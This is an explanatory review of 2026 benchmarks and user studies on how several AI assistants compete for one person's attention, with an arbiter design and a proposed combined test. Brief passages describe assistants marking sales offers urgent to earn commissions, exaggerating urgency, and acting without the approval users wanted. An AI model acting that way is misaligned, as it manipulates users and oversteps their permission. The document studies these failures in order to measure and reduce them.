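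However, a norm can cover cases that feedback handles badly. A rule that the banking assistant must always report large unrecognized payments would still apply after the user had dismissed 30 alerts. A norm of putting user benefit before revenue would discourage an assistant from marking a fare as urgent to earn a commission, even if users often bought the ticket.

Principles this general are less useful for deciding between two honest requests. An unnecessary interruption and the delay it causes to another assistant's question are arguably both side effects, but a model can't control a delay it can't see. To prevent such delays, the companies would need a more specific shared norm, such as checking with the arbiter before interrupting, and an arbiter that all four assistants could reach.

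## Testing how well assistants share a person's attention

A developer can train an assistant to wait, or build an arbiter that makes it wait, but still has to test whether the user is better off. Four studies published between August and October 2026 each measure part of this. In all four, the user has either one assistant or several working on the same project, so none shows what happens when a bank and a travel company both want the user's attention at the same moment.

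### An arbiter that asks on the assistants' behalf

*JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests an arbiter called Jarvis that sits between a user and one or more working assistants. Jarvis follows a record of what the assistants are doing but doesn't use their tools or do any of their work. When it judges that an assistant has reached a decision the user should make, it pauses the assistant, cancels its pending action, and asks the user one question. It then passes the answer to the assistant as guidance and lets the work continue.

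The benchmark has 20 tasks for a single assistant and 10 projects for several assistants. Half of the projects have two strands of work and half have three. Chen and Chen adapted the tasks and projects from more than 2,000 candidates and kept only tasks in which the need for the user arises partway through. In six of the 20 single-assistant tasks, for example, the assistant reaches a step that requires permission. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed profile that the assistants can't see.

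Each result gets a score from 0 to 100, and the efficiency of asking is the gain per request as a share of that scale:

efficiency = (average score with Jarvis − average score without) / (100 × average requests per task)

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the worker, Jarvis raised the average on the single tasks from 59.0 to 83.1 with 0.70 requests per task. That is a gain of 24.1 points for 70 requests per 100 tasks, an efficiency of 0.34. Chen and Chen tried six models as workers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol running Jarvis. All six improved on the single tasks, by 4.9 to 24.7 points, and the five with results on the projects improved by 12.5 to 28.2 points. Jarvis made 0.55 to 0.85 requests per single task and 0.44 to 1.00 per project.

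These are large gains for very few questions, but the choice of tasks partly guarantees them, because Chen and Chen included a task only if one answer from the user could plausibly repair the result. In the runs without Jarvis, the user can't be reached after giving the first instruction. The gains therefore show that a timely answer is valuable, but not that a separate arbiter does better than an assistant that asks for itself. Every task called for a decision from the user, so at 0.70 requests per task, Jarvis asked nothing in at least 30% of them.

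The efficiency formula also favors a quiet arbiter. These are the results on the projects when different models ran Jarvis and Claude Opus 4.8 did the work:

| Model running Jarvis | Gain in points | Requests per project | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 28.2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.4 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

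DeepSeek V4-Pro has the highest efficiency but the smallest gain. Most users would probably be willing to answer 0.7 more questions per project to get another 15.8 points. With only ten projects, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The main gap for the writer's problem is that the strands of a project share one outcome. Chen and Chen deliberately avoided putting unrelated tasks side by side, so Jarvis only has to find one decision that matters to the whole project and never has to choose between a coupon question and a fare. The user is also unusually patient and answers whenever Jarvis asks.

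### What a question costs the person who answers it

JarvisBench counts every request as one, however long or pointless it is. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge more for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. A language model rates each question's readability, r, from 0 to 20 and its value, v, from 0 to 10. The value is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. The attention cost of a session is the sum over its questions:

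A = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Each question therefore counts as 1 to 3 units. If the coupon question gets 16 for readability and 9 for value, it counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 units. Suppose the coding assistant also asks the writer to confirm which currency the shop uses, although the answer is in the project's files. That question is easier to read but less useful, so it might get 18 for readability and only 1 for value. It would then count as 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 units.

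Zhang and colleagues used this measure to test eight models on customer service and shopping tasks, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the assistants asked 2.84 questions per session and earned an average task reward of 49.4 out of 100. The researchers then imposed an *interruption budget*, an attention budget that caps the number of optional questions in a session:

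| Budget | Cut in attention cost | Reward points lost | Share of asking's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The assistants kept 86% to 94% of their total reward under these budgets. This overstates how well the budgets worked, because the assistants would have earned much of that reward without asking anything. The last column counts only the reward that questions added, and a one-question budget lost about half of it. Questions beyond the third earned about 1.8 reward points per unit of attention used. A user who would give up more than 1.8 points to save a unit of attention is better off with a three-question budget, and any other user is better off with no limit.

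Telling the assistants to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%, so a software-enforced cap seems much more dependable than an instruction. But giving every assistant the same cap would be wasteful. On telephone support tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

A cap also doesn't determine which questions the assistant asks, so Zhang and colleagues added *memory-guided review*. Before the assistant asks a question, its model checks the question against a memory that holds the user's earlier replies word for word and a summary of the assistant's findings. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it.

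Under the same budgets, the review reduced the attention used by another 13%, while the average reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. A version without the memory did worse than no review when both used the same amount of attention, which makes sense if the most avoidable questions are those the user has already answered. On shopping tasks, the full version sometimes mistook an option listed on a product page for a preference the shopper had stated, and so failed to ask about it.

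To check the cost formula, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they picked the conversation with the higher attention cost as more tiring 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The value rating alone matched their choices 73.6% of the time and the number of words in the questions only 56.7%, so pointless questions apparently tire people more than long ones.

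This is good support for a formula whose weights the researchers had fixed in advance, but it comes from two people who read transcripts and were not being interrupted themselves. The formula ignores timing, so the coupon question counts as 1.3 units whether it arrives in the middle of a paragraph or at the end. The budget also covers only one assistant, so four assistants with three questions each could still ask the writer 12 questions.

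### Supervising several coding assistants

The users in both of those benchmarks are simulated. For *ParallelPilot*, Long and colleagues studied real developers, beginning with interviews with 14 who regularly run several coding assistants at once. Many had started doing so to fill the time while one assistant worked. They then had to watch for signs that another needed attention, such as a spinner that had stopped. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, both of which needed immediate action. Ten of the 14 had arranged their screens to show every session at a glance, but they often missed updates when they looked away even briefly.

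Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each session, and shows all the assistants on one dashboard. When an assistant has a question, its card turns yellow and blinks. Sixteen developers each worked two 20-minute blocks, one with the tool and one without. Each block had six tickets (small programming jobs).

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
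|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 | 14 |
| Most assistants in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an assistant finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the assistants (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an assistant (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. With 16 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, but the developers' comments suggest why there may have been no improvement. The dashboard showed when an assistant was stuck, but not whether a busy one was taking the right approach. Some developers also said that checking each session by hand had helped them remember what it was doing, and one described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation."

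An arbiter could have the same effect on the writer, who might answer more questions but understand each one less. A test that only counted answers would score this as an improvement.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the dashboard, because the tool also planned the work. There was little competition between questions for the developers' attention, since all six tickets belonged to one application and only one ticket required a product or policy decision. Unlike the writer, the developers also had nothing to do except supervise.

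### Two tasks and too little time

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simulating an ordinary week. Its testbed, Proactivity-Gym, has ten scenarios in which one assistant helps a simulated user over seven to ten simulated days. Messages don't get through when the user is asleep or busy. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the assistant do without approval.

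Each scenario also contains a moment when two tasks compete. In one, the user has 20 minutes free on the phone. Reviewing a monitor purchase takes 10 minutes, and orders close at noon. Discussing the warranty takes 20 minutes, but the user can add one within 30 days. The assistant gets credit only if it reviews the purchase now and explicitly postpones the warranty discussion.

Claude Opus 5 did this in 51.7% of runs, and every other model averaged below 20%. Across all 23 combinations of a model with the software that runs it, assistants chose the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly deferred the other only 11% of the time, so some of the failures came from not mentioning the second task at all. Counting these as failures is strict but reasonable for shared attention, since a user who hears nothing can't tell whether a request is waiting or forgotten. Opus 5's score also varied with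 the software, from 41.1% in Claude Code to 62.2% in OpenClaw, an open-source alternative.

Oh and colleagues also compared how people and language models judge trust. Thirty people read week-long logs in which the assistant always got the task right but sometimes acted without the approval the user wanted, or asked for approval the user had already given. On a five-point scale, trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them.

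Language models acting as judges were far more lenient, giving Opus 5 an average trust rating of about 4.25 out of 5 even though it chose the level of independence the user wanted only 52.4% of the time. Their trust ratings mostly reflected how well the assistant did the task. A test of shared attention should therefore not rely on a language model to measure trust.

In each scenario, one assistant has both competing tasks and can look up both deadlines. In the writer's case, each company knows only one of the deadlines.

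### Newer tests

No test from October or November 2026 appears to fill this gap. *HALO* (2026) has one assistant decide, at a series of checkpoints, whether to keep observing, look something up or notify the user. Each checkpoint is independent, so the test doesn't account for how many messages the assistant has just sent. The benchmark from Paliskara and colleagues puts several assistants in competition, but each works for a different user.

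*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) examines what five voice assistants do after the user interrupts them while they are reporting a result. They resumed the unfinished report 74% of the time when the user had asked them to pause, but only 49% when the user had asked a question. An arbiter that holds requests back depends on assistants being able to resume them later, so a test should also check whether they can.

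### A proposal for a combined test

The existing parts could make a fuller test. The design below is a proposal, and nobody has run it.

A simulated user spends a day writing a document, with a meeting in the afternoon. Five assistants from different makers work for this person: the coding, travel, banking and calendar assistants, and one that shops. They can't see one another's messages. Each has tasks of its own with a result that the designers can score, and the arbiter under test controls what reaches the user. The designers plant these events:

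| Time | Event | Good handling |
|---|---|---|
| From 9:00 | The shopping assistant sends eight offers during the day and marks them all urgent | Hold them and trust its labels less |
| 10:30 | The travel and calendar assistants both report that tomorrow's flight is an hour late | Deliver one message |
| 11:00 | The coding assistant has three questions | Deliver them together at a break |
| 14:10 | The banking assistant detects a fraudulent payment | Deliver the alert at once |
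| 15:00 | The calendar assistant advises going to the meeting, and the travel assistant advises moving it | Check the facts, then ask one question if necessary |

The test should include two versions of the contradiction. In the first, a chat message would show that the organizer has already canceled the meeting, so the arbiter could resolve the contradiction without asking the user. *Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for always-on assistants, similarly includes tasks in which chat messages reveal a conflict that the calendar doesn't show. In the second version, there would be no such message, and the choice would depend on what the user wants.

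The designers also need to decide how urgent each message is before the test, or they might be tempted to count whatever the arbiter delivered as urgent. In *Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!* (2026), two researchers independently rated the urgency of 60 everyday notifications before the experiment began. Five raters, as in the procedure for cars, would be safer. Neither the assistants nor the arbiter should see the ratings.

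If every test used the same day, an arbiter could do well by learning that banks are always right and shops always exaggerate. The tests should therefore vary the timing and which assistant exaggerates, and many days should have no emergency. They should also include some assistants that were not in the arbiter's training. Running each assistant alone with the user first would show how much of any loss comes from sharing.

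### Scoring the simulated day

For emergencies, the test could borrow a rule from *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), in which an assistant has to tell the user when an ingredient has finished cooking. An alert counts only if it arrives within a set window. A premature alert scores zero even if a correct one follows, so an assistant can't succeed by sending alerts constantly. For the fraud, the window could open when the payment appears and close when the thief makes another purchase 20 minutes later. The log should record when the bank sent the alert and when the user received it, to show whether the assistant or the arbiter caused a miss.

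The second score is delay, the time each question waits multiplied by its delay weight. The third is total attention cost. It uses the formula from Zhang and colleagues, but applies it to alerts and advice as well as questions, and adds a penalty for messages that arrive while the user is busy. The fourth is the assistants' average task score, from 0 to 100.

Because the designers know everything that will happen, they can work out the ideal schedule in advance and report how far the arbiter falls short of it. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (2026) proposes a similar measure, which it calls regret, for displays that people use while doing something else. The ideal schedule is a harsh standard because no arbiter can foresee the fraud at 14:10. The pairwise policy from Wang and colleagues would be a fairer second comparison, since it uses only what a controller could know at the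 time.

To illustrate why the scores should stay separate, suppose each useful message takes 1.3 units of attention and each useless one takes 2.2, ignoring the extra attention taken by bad timing. Nine of the day's 16 messages are useless: the eight offers and the second report of the late flight. Only the offers and the fraud alert are labeled urgent, and six of the offers arrive before the alert. The user has four decisions to make, three for the coding assistant and one about the meeting.

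| Arbiter | Emergencies missed | Decisions never made | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers everything | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 | 28.9 |
| Delivers the first six messages marked urgent | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 | 13.2 |
| Delivers nothing | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Follows the ideal schedule | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 | 7.8 |

The ideal schedule delivers six messages: the fraud alert, one report about the flight, the three coding questions, and one question about the meeting. If arbiters are scored only on how little of the person's attention they use, the one that delivers nothing scores best. The fixed cap also looks much better than delivering everything, even though the exaggerating assistant uses up the cap before the fraud occurs.

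A single day of testing reveals little about rare failures. If an arbiter misses one emergency in 20, the test must include 59 days with an emergency to have a 95% chance of catching at least one miss. The main reason to use simulation is that it makes running that many days easy.

### What needs real people and weeks of use

A simulated user reads later messages in the day as carefully as the first unless the test's designers program it to tire. If they do, the test measures only the designers' guess about how people tire. Simpler choices about the simulated user can also change a result. With GPT-6-Astra and a budget of one question, memory-guided review raised the reward by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what the assistant asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when users followed the original benchmarks' instructions.

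Simulation is enough to check whether the fraud alert gets through, whether duplicates merge and how long questions wait. A one-day laboratory study with real writers could measure how long they take to return to the document after an interruption and whether they understood what they agreed to. Its results could also be used to set the extra penalty for interrupting someone who is busy.

Alarm fatigue and trust can't be tested in a single session, because both depend on the user's earlier experiences. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* suggests mistiming a notification on purpose in the second session, then tracking how often people manually override the system in later ones. If the override rate rises and never comes back down, the system has lost their trust.

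A field study of several assistants might last six weeks. Researchers would randomly assign people to an arbiter that lets many useless alerts through or to one that lets few through. The studies of nurses could not separate the effect of many alarms from the effect of being busy, and random assignment would address this. Participants would agree beforehand to receive a harmless test alert each week that looks like a real emergency, without knowing when it would come. The researchers would compare how many people missed the alert, and how quickly the others responded, in the first and last weeks.

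The test alerts have to be rare, because one every day would teach people that urgent alerts are usually worth opening, which would prevent the fatigue the study is meant to measure. The study therefore needs many people or many weeks to collect enough data. With 100 people in each group and one test alert per person per week, each group produces 100 responses a week. That is enough to distinguish a group that misses 5% of its emergencies from one that misses 20%, but far too few to distinguish 5% from 7%.
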